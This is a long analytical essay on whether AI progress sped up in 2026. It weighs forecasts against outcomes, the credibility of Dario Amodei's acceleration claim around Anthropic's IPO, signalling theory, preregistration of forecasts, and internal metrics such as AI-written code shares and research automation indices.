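People who had forecast very fast progress found 2025 slower than they expected. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was close to the lead author's median forecast when they began writing. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that measurable progress ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. For example, the scenario had the best score on SWE-bench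 Verified reaching 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion.

Cotra's record for that year was similar. She overestimated nearly every benchmark score and predicted revenue of about $17 billion, just over half the actual figure.

### Forecasts for 2026

This year the errors have mostly gone the other way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, that asked how long the best 80 per cent time horizon would be by the end of 2026. It was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among AI experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a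 figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

That exceeded the public's forecast more than seven months early. The experts had in effect predicted that the horizon would double about every seven months, but nearly all the growth they expected by December appeared within three weeks. Some of this surprise came from an outdated starting point. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, before the survey opened, so the panel was partly guessing the score of a model that already existed.

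Even so, the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours can be right only if the horizon barely grows for the rest of the year. They also seem to have expected growth to slow sharply later. A horizon that doubled every seven months would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but their median date for eight hours was 2030. The institute itself has concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

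By March, Cotra thought her forecast of 24 hours for December was much too low. METR had put the 50 per cent horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. That measurement alone could not show that her forecast was wrong, because its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could have been hardly better than its predecessor or already past her December forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she relies more on the ten months still to come and on agents that had already written a browser and a compiler, work that would take people weeks or months.

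Her August scoring of ten other predictions shows how much can depend on one doubtful case. In January she had picked five tasks that she thought AI had an 80 per cent chance of managing by the end of the year and five harder ones with a 20 per cent chance, so she expected about five successes. By 13 August, three-fifths of the period had passed, so three successes would have been on schedule. She judged that AI had done, or probably could do, three of the easier tasks: finishing a Pokémon game, solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad and making a simple story game. Those three alone would put progress on schedule. If the mathematics paper counts as a fourth success, the milestones arrived about a third faster than she forecast, which fits her own estimate of 30 to 50 per cent.

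Greenblatt's expectations are harder to compare with events. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's rate of progress at about twice its earlier rate. Zvi Mowshowitz responded that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt's April post, Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), gives a figure of 1.15 to 1.2 times, but as an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up progress on 1 April. He thought AI tools were as valuable to engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as working 1.6 times as fast would be. Overall progress sped up much less because it also depends on other kinds of research work, computing power and data.

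His estimate covers only AI's contribution, while METR's doubling includes every cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, which would put AI's contribution at a speedup of roughly 1.8 times. Either that contribution grew very quickly between April and October, or at least one of the estimates is wrong. The April figure was not a forecast for the year, so the gap does not show that such a forecast failed.

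In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, also from April, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to just under 30 per cent. He had seen much faster progress than he expected on large software projects whose results are easy to check.

A predicted date can move because progress surprised the forecasters, but also because different people are answering or the forecasters have improved their method. People often treat any move as a sign of surprise, for example when the running forecast for general AI changes on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. In August, the AI Futures Project reported in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that its dates had become slightly earlier and that it had noticeably improved its model. The year before, its dates had moved later.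 Such changes show at most which way a forecaster was surprised, not how far progress on any particular measure exceeded expectations.

*AI 2027* appears to be too slow on one measure for 2026 and too fast on another. The scenario has AI speeding up AI software research by 1.9 times at the end of the year, and Mowshowitz interprets METR's result to mean that reality is several months ahead of this. But a timeline model tuned to the scenario's speed gave an 80 per cent time horizon of about three working weeks by then. Reaching that would take more than five doublings of the figure METR published in May.

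Progress in 2026 has been faster than Cotra expected and, in at least one field, faster than Greenblatt expected. It has very probably also been faster than most of the institute's experts expected. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and he suggests that anyone who was surprised had probably made a mistake earlier.

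Anthropic does not seem to have been surprised either. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company started the process with METR "in anticipation of progress continuing to accelerate". Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027, so it can hardly say that fast progress in 2026 contradicts its forecast. Surprise is therefore a poor reason for Anthropic to slow down, though other people may still have good reason to use that argument. To justify slowing down, Anthropic has to argue that progress is too fast for safety work to keep up.

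### Why revenue is a different forecast

Amodei said in May that Anthropic's revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, when the company had planned for 10 times a year. The difference is large, though smaller than it sounds. At the higher rate revenue triples in a quarter, instead of rising by nearly 80 per cent, so it was doubling about twice as often as planned.

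This does not mean that models were improving twice as fast as planned, because revenue also depends on prices, on how many customers hear about a product and on whether the company has enough chips to serve them. A steadily improving model can also become useful to a whole profession quite suddenly. In the 2025 survey, revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, although the benchmark forecasts were mostly close.

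The industry's total revenue growth can speed up even when no single company's growth does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised 8 times in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about 10 times a year and OpenAI's 3 to 4 times, and he attributes the trend to Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total.

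### Recording forecasts before the results

Anyone who looks at enough measures will find some that beat their forecasts. Suppose a company tracks 20 unrelated measures with well-calibrated forecasts, so that each result has a 10 per cent chance of landing above the expected range. On average two of them will, and the chance that at least one does is 88 per cent. A chief executive who mentioned only those would describe each one accurately but give a false impression of overall progress. Someone could cite Cybench from the 2025 survey as evidence that AI was beating expectations, or SWE-bench Verified as evidence that it was falling short.

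The same thing can happen with a single set of data if people choose how to analyse it afterwards. The AI Futures Project got its figure of 65 per cent by averaging its results by category. The median of its individual predictions is 84 per cent, but nearly half of those predictions were about computing power, so the group had good reason to prefer the lower figure. Lorica reports that METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

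Some selection is unintentional. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have worked hardest to improve their models. Cotra admits that she chose her ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI.

Medical researchers deal with this problem by preregistering their trials. They publicly record the main outcome and the planned analysis before they have the results, so they cannot later promote whichever outcome looks best. A developer could do the same before testing each new model, recording which measure matters most, the score it expects, an 80 per cent interval and the date of the test. It would also set how much computing power the model may use and what to do if the model gets every question right.

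Developers already make forecasts that they could use. METR, as quoted by Mowshowitz, lists "forecasts of a future model's metrics" among the data it saw at Anthropic. No developer appears to routinely publish such forecasts before the results are known.

Developers could also preregister forecasts of acceleration itself. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely the rate of progress would be to more than triple if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. They defined tripling by example, as every year bringing as much improvement as the previous three years had, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. A developer could make this a stricter test by naming an index and a baseline period.

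Commercial secrecy need not prevent any of this. A company could keep its forecast private at first and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the forecast document. Including some random text in the document makes it impractical to work out the forecast from the hash. Once the company releases the document, anyone can check that it hasn't been altered. But a hash alone would let a company record ten different forecasts and reveal only the most convenient one. To prevent this, an outside body would have to keep a list of every forecast and make sure that the company eventually published them all.

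A company that wanted to look surprised could also set its forecasts too low, which might only become apparent after several results. If the company sets its 80 per cent intervals honestly, about four in five results should fall inside them, and the rest should fall above them about as often as below. Outside forecasters could predict the same scores, and if a result surprised them as well, the company's surprise would be much easier to believe.

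## What an executive's statement proves on its own

Until METR reported in November, outsiders had little evidence besides Amodei's word that AI progress had sped up. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely he was to make the claim if it was true than if it was false, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before reading the essay a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that progress sped up sharply over the summer. She also thinks that an executive in Amodei's position would announce a speed-up 90 per cent of the time if it had happened and 45 per cent of the time if it had not, a likelihood ratio of 2. In 1,000 such situations, progress would speed up in 300, and the executive would announce it in 270 of them. He would also announce a speed-up in 315 of the 700 situations without one. He would therefore be right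 in 270 of his 585 announcements, so the reader should raise her probability from 30 to 46 per cent.

If the executive would have made the claim 90 per cent of the time whether or not it was true, she should stay at 30 per cent. If he would have made it 90 per cent of the time if it was true but only 9 per cent of the time if it was false, she should go up to 81 per cent. With the original numbers, her probability would have fallen to 7 per cent if he had said nothing.

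If a second executive independently made the same claim, with the same likelihood ratio, her estimate would rise from 46 to 63 per cent. But Altman and Musk were replying to Amodei, who had cited OpenAI's chief scientist, so treating all four statements as independent would count some of the same evidence twice.

The 45 per cent covers lies, honest mistakes, and the possibility that progress was fast but no faster than before. Even if progress had not sped up, Amodei had reason to call for pacing after the attack on Hugging Face, and someone alarmed by fast progress can easily describe it as accelerating. His essay is therefore better evidence that progress is fast than that it sped up.

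His record gives some idea of how often he overstates. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Seven months later, news articles reported him saying that this had come true at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* calls those reports a fair summary of his words but concludes that the claim was probably wrong. One such case is a reason not to lower the 45 per cent figure very far, but it isn't enough to determine what the figure should be.

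### Reasons to overstate and to understate

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote the essay. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement, the document US regulators require before a public offering. It published the full filing on 26 October, six weeks after the essay, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The offering raised $81.3 billion from 980 million shares sold at $83 each, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). About 956 million of those shares were new, so each extra dollar on the share price brought the company nearly $1 billion.

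Anthropic also needs investors to believe that rapid progress will continue for years. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the company's purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, at about $895 billion, compared with $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Those commitments would be hard to justify if models were about to stop improving.

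Customers choosing a supplier for several years prefer the one whose models will improve fastest, and many researchers want to work where progress is quickest. Other researchers want to know that their employer takes the danger seriously. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that two Anthropic researchers had recently left, both warning about the race to build more powerful AI. Expressing alarm about speed can also help a company get regulation that suits it, such as rules that only large developers can afford to follow.

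Developers also have reasons to understate progress. Under Anthropic's policy, the company takes on duties if progress accelerates dramatically. Moran reports that advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm, and an admission that models are improving too fast to control would help the groups' case. Detailed figures could also show rivals which uses of AI speed up research most.

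Anthropic may have acted on some of these reasons. METR found that the public version of the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as the Associated Press reported in November. That risk report and an essay in which the company's chief executive called the acceleration drastic were published within about a month of each other. They may differ because a risk report, unlike an essay, can lead to new duties, or because the report relied on older data.

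### The case for sincerity and the case for self-interest

Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks Amodei is "mostly honest" and a true believer. He points out that Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had any power to bring it about, and that a person who has to satisfy investors can still care about other things. Outlook India found no evidence that Amodei timed the essay to help the offering.

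A better argument for believing Amodei is that METR had been examining Anthropic's internal data since mid-August. He knew that an outside group might soon contradict him, and in the essay he recommended METR as an evaluator. Anthropic could redact METR's report, but METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had done so. This should lower the 45 per cent, perhaps by a lot.

He also had less to gain from a brief rise in the share price than most chief executives would. Lock-up terms restrict the co-founders' share sales for up to a year, and the co-founders together control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders can't remove him for disappointing them. But the company did gain from a high price on the day it sold shares.

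Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" as one reading of the essay, though he doesn't share it. He also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI with "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper has an obvious interest in the matter, but an American company could plausibly have the motive it describes.

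Critics can also cite Anthropic's S-1 filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", by which he means recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. On that reading, Amodei warned the public about a process that his company presents to investors as essential.

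Amodei could have acted out of self-interest without lying. He could believe every word and still have picked a convenient time to publish it, or have looked less hard for evidence against it. His motives matter only if they affect how much more likely he is to make the claim when it is true than when it is false. A selfish executive who fears exposure may be a more reliable witness than a sincere one who is easily alarmed.

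### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much people can learn from such statements in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a speaker knows a fact, a listener acts on her best guess about it, and the speaker wants that guess to be somewhat wrong.

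Suppose the acceleration factor is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 3, and an executive knows its value but wants the public to think it is 0.2 higher. If the public believed exact figures, he would add 0.2 to the truth. People would learn to subtract 0.2, and he would start adding more, until the public could learn nothing from exact figures.

Vague statements can still be credible. Say the executive calls progress "somewhat faster" when the factor is below 1.6 and "drastically faster" when it is above. People who understand this will guess the middle of the range each phrase covers, which is 1.3 for the weaker phrase and 2.3 for the stronger. If the true factor is exactly 1.6, he wants people to believe 1.8, which is equally far from both guesses. He does better with "drastically" above 1.6 and with "somewhat" below it, so he has no reason to use the wrong phrase. But the public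 learns only which of two wide ranges the factor is in, and the stronger phrase covers 70 per cent of the possibilities. If he wanted people to overestimate the factor by 0.5 or more, they could learn nothing from him.

When listeners can't check a claim, a vague phrase may be all that a speaker with a stake in the matter can credibly offer. So the lack of a figure in Amodei's essay doesn't mean he was hiding a small one. A speaker can credibly say more by making a claim that people will be able to check later, or by giving something up to back the claim.

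### Costly signals

Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) when a costly act makes a claim believable. In his simplest example, employers can't tell which workers produce 1 unit and which produce 2, so they pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit of it costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. If employers require 1.5 units, the more productive workers get the education because they spend 0.75 to raise their pay by 1. The less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 for the same raise, so they don't, and employers can then use education to tell the two groups apart.

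This works only because education is a bigger burden for one group than for the other. So when a developer says progress has sped up, the useful signals are those that would harm it more if the claim were false. The table lists five things a developer can do, from the least to the most burdensome for an honest company.

| What the developer does | Cost if the claim is true | Extra cost if the claim is false |
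|---|---|---|
| Publishes a post | Almost none | Some lost credibility, if anyone can check |
| Puts the claim in a securities filing | Lawyers' time, and rivals can read it | Possible damages to investors |
| Gives outside assessors access | Weeks of staff time and a risk of leaks | The assessors may contradict it |
| Delays a release | Lost sales | None |
| Halts training | Idle chips and a smaller lead over rivals | None |

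Delays and halts are expensive, but they are poor evidence that progress has sped up, since a six-week halt sacrifices less progress when progress is slow. They can show that a developer takes the danger seriously, as long as it had no other reason to wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* reports that Altman ruled out a stock offering for OpenAI this year, citing AI safety. Postponing an offering can be very costly, but falling markets were also leading other companies to postpone theirs.

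The size of the cost matters too. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter averaged about $1.3 billion a week, so a late release that reduced sales by 5 per cent would cost it about $65 million a week. The 14-day wait that Amodei announced on 30 November applies to research on future models, not to sales. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading after news of that wait and a delay of at least six weeks to its next pretraining run. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors expected the measures to cost much.

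Giving outside assessors access is a much smaller burden on a developer than halting training, and it is much better evidence for Amodei's claim because the assessors can find out whether the claim is true. How much better depends on what they are allowed to see and publish.

### Wording that resists checking

Amodei's main claim is that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since "roughly this summer". He doesn't name a measure, and "faster" could mean faster than in the spring or than the average since 2023. Because the start date is approximate, someone testing the claim could pick whichever month gives the answer they want.

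He also writes that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic". He has data to support this for Anthropic, but for the rest of the industry he relies largely on what competitors publish. If one developer turned out not to have sped up, he could still say that the industry as a whole had. "Starting to happen" is also vague, since developers have used AI to write some of their code for years.

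Promises can be just as hard to test. On the day of the listing, Amodei said Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Anthropic decides what is necessary, so it could keep this promise without slowing down. The 14-day wait is easier to check because its length is fixed, but Anthropic still decides which models count as advancing the frontier.

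Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, makes a much more precise claim. It reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Because the claim specifies a group, a measure and a baseline, someone with access to the company's records could verify it quickly. But the baseline averages five years of rapid change, so the figure cannot show whether the growth sped up this summer. More code also doesn't necessarily mean better models.

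Amodei could have made the September claim equally testable by stating how many points Anthropic's capability index gained between June and September and how many it gained in the same months of 2025. He may have had good reasons not to, such as keeping information from rivals. American securities law also limits publicity for an offering before the company files publicly. In 2004, Google's founders gave an interview to Playboy while the company was preparing to go public, and Google had to reprint it in its prospectus.

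### What the stock-market filing adds

The October filing is more specific about how Anthropic uses AI than about how fast its models are improving. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its statement that the company's models write "a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research". Anthropic also warns that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Neither statement gives a rate of progress. The filing comes closest in a remark Cotra found, that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

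Investors who bought shares in the offering can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to be accurate. Government approval gives it no such reason, because regulators do not vouch for a filing. The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

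The law is more lenient about forecasts. Under a 1995 statute, a public company is generally safe from private lawsuits over a failed forecast if it labelled the forecast as one and warned of the specific things that could go wrong, or if the investor can't prove that the company knew the forecast was false. The statute excludes initial public offerings, so it didn't cover Anthropic's October filing, but it can cover forecasts Anthropic makes now that it is public. Courts may still protect forecasts in an offering document if they come with specific warnings. The Supreme Court ruled in a 2015 case about the company Omnicare that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it.

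Amodei's claim in the essay is about the recent past, so the protection for forecasts would not apply to it. But because the essay was not part of the registration statement, an investor suing over it would normally have to prove that Amodei knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The vagueness that makes "drastically faster" hard to check may well also make it hard to sue over, because courts tend to dismiss lawsuits over words too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

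The warnings in the filing are weaker evidence than they look. Companies list every danger they can think of, partly because a warning helps protect them if the danger becomes real. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. But a company can be sued for describing something as only a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, to proceed on that ground.

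Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check* reports that Anthropic warned investors that AI-assisted research could make capabilities advance faster than its ability to develop safety measures. In September, Amodei had argued that developers needed to slow down so that risk prevention had time to keep up, which sounds more like a present problem than a possible one. The two statements are compatible if he meant that safety work was in danger of falling behind, but an investor could fairly ask whether he believes it already has.

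### The proposal to subpoena the evidence

Congress could demand the evidence behind these statements. Zvi Mowshowitz, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants it to subpoena Anthropic so that members can see METR's full report and whatever else the company and Amodei know. METR gave Anthropic a roughly 100-page report, and the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

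A congressional committee can order a company to hand over documents or an executive to testify on subjects related to possible legislation, which clearly include the pace of AI development. Refusing can be a crime, as can knowingly lying to the committee. Amodei would therefore risk more by exaggerating in testimony than in an essay. Internal documents might be more useful than testimony, because staff who wrote a forecast or memo to plan their own work had less reason to impress the public.

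A subpoena could also do harm. Companies generally can't refuse one to protect trade secrets. A committee can keep the documents confidential, but a leak could show rivals, including foreign ones, how to speed up their own research. Companies that expect subpoenas may write less down or stop inviting groups like METR to examine them. To limit these risks, a committee could ask for the redacted report first and read it in private.

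Members would need expert help to interpret what they received. METR's researchers had about 11 weeks and roughly 15 interviews with key staff, and they still changed their minds several times about what might hold back further progress. To settle a claim about the whole industry, Congress would need comparable records from OpenAI, Google and other developers as well as Anthropic's documents.

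## The evidence a developer holds inside the company

A developer can check a claim about its own speed against its records of how its unreleased models score, how much computing power went into each one and how much work its staff hand over to AI. METR saw all of this at Anthropic, along with headcounts and spending on AI agents, according to the report passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. Most of this information remains secret, but Anthropic and OpenAI have published some figures. Model scores measure progress directly, while the other records measure what goes into it or how AI changes people's work, so estimating a rate of progress from them requires further assumptions.

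### Scores of unreleased models

A developer finishes training a model before customers can use it, so its internal scores are more up to date than public ones. The Indian Express reports that METR's review covered three unreleased Anthropic models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put Anthropic's acceleration at 1.9 times, compared with 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, because METR included the newer models.

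Adding unreleased models can also make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's models improve by 15 points a year and reach customers four months after training ends. A chart might place the older models at their release dates and the newest, unreleased one at the end of its training. Sixteen months of progress, or 20 points, then appears to have taken 12 months, which makes progress look a third faster than it was. To avoid this, the developer has to date every model by the end of its training and include unreleased models from earlier years. The earliest unreleased model on METR's list is from 2022.

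A model can also score higher by using more computing power on each question, so METR looked at both the scores of Anthropic's agents and how much computing power they used on the test tasks.

### Computing power and algorithmic efficiency

A developer can improve its models by training them with more computing power or by using that power more efficiently. If this year's training method reaches the same score as last year's with a third of the calculations, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Multiplying the growth in computing power by the growth in algorithmic efficiency gives the growth in "effective" computing power.

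Suppose a company's computing power grows fourfold each year and its efficiency threefold, so that its effective computing power grows twelvefold, and that every twelvefold increase adds the same number of points to its capability index. To double its rate of progress, the company needs two such increases in a year, which means growing its effective computing power 144-fold. If its computing power still grows only fourfold, its efficiency has to grow 36-fold, which is more than three triplings in a year instead of one.

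METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. If METR is right and the example is roughly realistic, progress in methods must have sped up considerably more than progress in the models did.

Efficiency is measured as whatever improvement added training compute doesn't explain, so it includes the effects of better data, more researchers and more chips for experiments. A jump in efficiency therefore doesn't show that AI caused it, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Developers also usually measure efficiency on small models because large ones are expensive to train, but a method that saves computing power on small models may save less on large ones.

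### The share of code that AI writes

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic counts lines that reach production and that it can trace to Claude. Its executives have given a higher figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The company considers the lower figure conservative because its tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from automatic tools other than Claude.

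Claude's share of the code can rise steeply because there is more code, even if people write as much as they ever did. A high share therefore does not mean that Claude has taken over the same share of the work. Anthropic also says that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who used to merge 100 lines a day would now merge 800. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of them, the other 160 lines would be more than the engineer's entire previous output. The gaps in the tracing probably explain much of that remainder, since one employee says they have not written any code for about five months.

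The comparison with 2024 is better evidence than the five-year average that Anthropic puts at the top of the same article. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude could run code itself, and climbed faster in 2026. That timing is some evidence that Claude caused the increase, but weaker evidence of the code's value. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

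In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April that cut a class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes are a real improvement, but they did not save the company four years of work, because by Anthropic's account nobody would otherwise have done it.

Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic reported all these figures itself, without an audit, days after filing to go public.

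### The share of research that AI leads

In September, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. The index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision, a level Anthropic calls AL4. The estimated share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

Anthropic used its own models as raters. They might be too generous to work by a similar model, and switching to a newer rater could change the share without any change in the work. People could check the ratings by rating a random sample of 400 pieces of work without seeing the model's answers. At half an hour each, that would take only 200 hours, and the sampling error would be about 4 percentage points either way. They would also have to rate some work from February to check that the standard had stayed the same.

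Benjamin Todd extrapolates the index and estimates that Claude will be leading most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first quarter of the work was, which seems unlikely if people hand over the easiest work first.

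Choosing what to do next may be one of the harder parts of research. Anthropic tested Claude on this using 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Claude saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's. Opus 4.5's suggestions were judged better 51 per cent of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, five months later, 64 per cent. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 per cent of the time. The test shows that Claude's judgement is improving, but not that Claude chooses better than researchers do.

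On 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its own goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

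Interventions are easier to count than leadership, but this figure leaves out the tasks that failed. If agents succeeded at 60 per cent of their tasks and needed help with 55 per cent of those successes, they would have completed only 27 per cent of all tasks on their own. The figure also counts a one-word approval the same as a complete change of plan. As agents improve, people give them harder tasks, so the share needing help could stay level for a year while the agents got much better.

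### Speed-up on a fixed task

Keeping the task the same avoids that last problem. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

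The figure of 52 measures how much faster the code runs, not how much faster Anthropic's researchers work. It also depends on how wasteful the code was at the start. Engineers have already spent years removing waste from the code that trains Anthropic's large models, so Claude could not make that code 52 times as fast. Anthropic warns readers not to treat the number as a real training speed-up. The comparison between models is more useful, because every model started from the same code.

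A result on a chosen problem may also fail to carry over to the company's main work. In another experiment, Anthropic's agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers recovered 23 per cent of the possible improvement in about a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined agent time, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

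In November, METR tried a fixed task that also measures people's time. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, which is code that gives an existing model further training. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast with the newer model.

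This design is better than asking people how much faster they feel they work, because random assignment stops the keenest users from all picking the newer model, and the script's running time is an objective measure. But it was a pilot on one task, which suits AI unusually well because a computer can score every attempt in minutes. The 1.8 figure also compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it.

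### Staff estimates of their own speed

Staff have given much higher numbers. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, and the median answer was 4 times as much. In informal Slack polls, staff using the company's most capable internal model in October reported being about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

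METR considered the Slack polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because gains for individuals don't add up to the same gain for the company. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It said that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and that its own research had shown how badly people judge such effects. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommended fixing these faults and reporting other evidence that might give earlier warning.

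The meaning of "4 times as productive" is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one strict interpretation, in which Anthropic would be equally well off with no AI if all its technical staff worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing. The article describes a gain of that size as very unlikely. An employee who answered "4" may have been thinking only of the tasks she gives to Claude.

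The mean of researchers' reported speedups can also overstate how much faster a project gets. Suppose one researcher reports that AI makes her 2 times as fast and a colleague reports 22 times, for a mean of 12. If a project needs work that would take each of them an hour without AI, one after the other, AI cuts the total from 120 minutes to about 33, which makes the project only 3.7 times as fast. Very large speedups for a few people raise the mean a lot but do little to shorten the slowest part of a shared project. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median speedup of 2 and a mean of more than 3 for its heavy users.

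People outside Anthropic report smaller gains. In a survey described on METR's *Featured Research* page, 349 technical workers estimated that the value of their work had changed by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubts the gains were that large. Value is a more demanding measure than speed, because a person may finish twice as many tasks without producing twice the value if some of the added tasks hardly matter.

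### From individual uplift to company speed

A 12-fold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company can both be right. Suppose a project takes one unit of time without AI, and AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast. That share now takes p/s, and the rest still takes 1 − p. The whole project therefore runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

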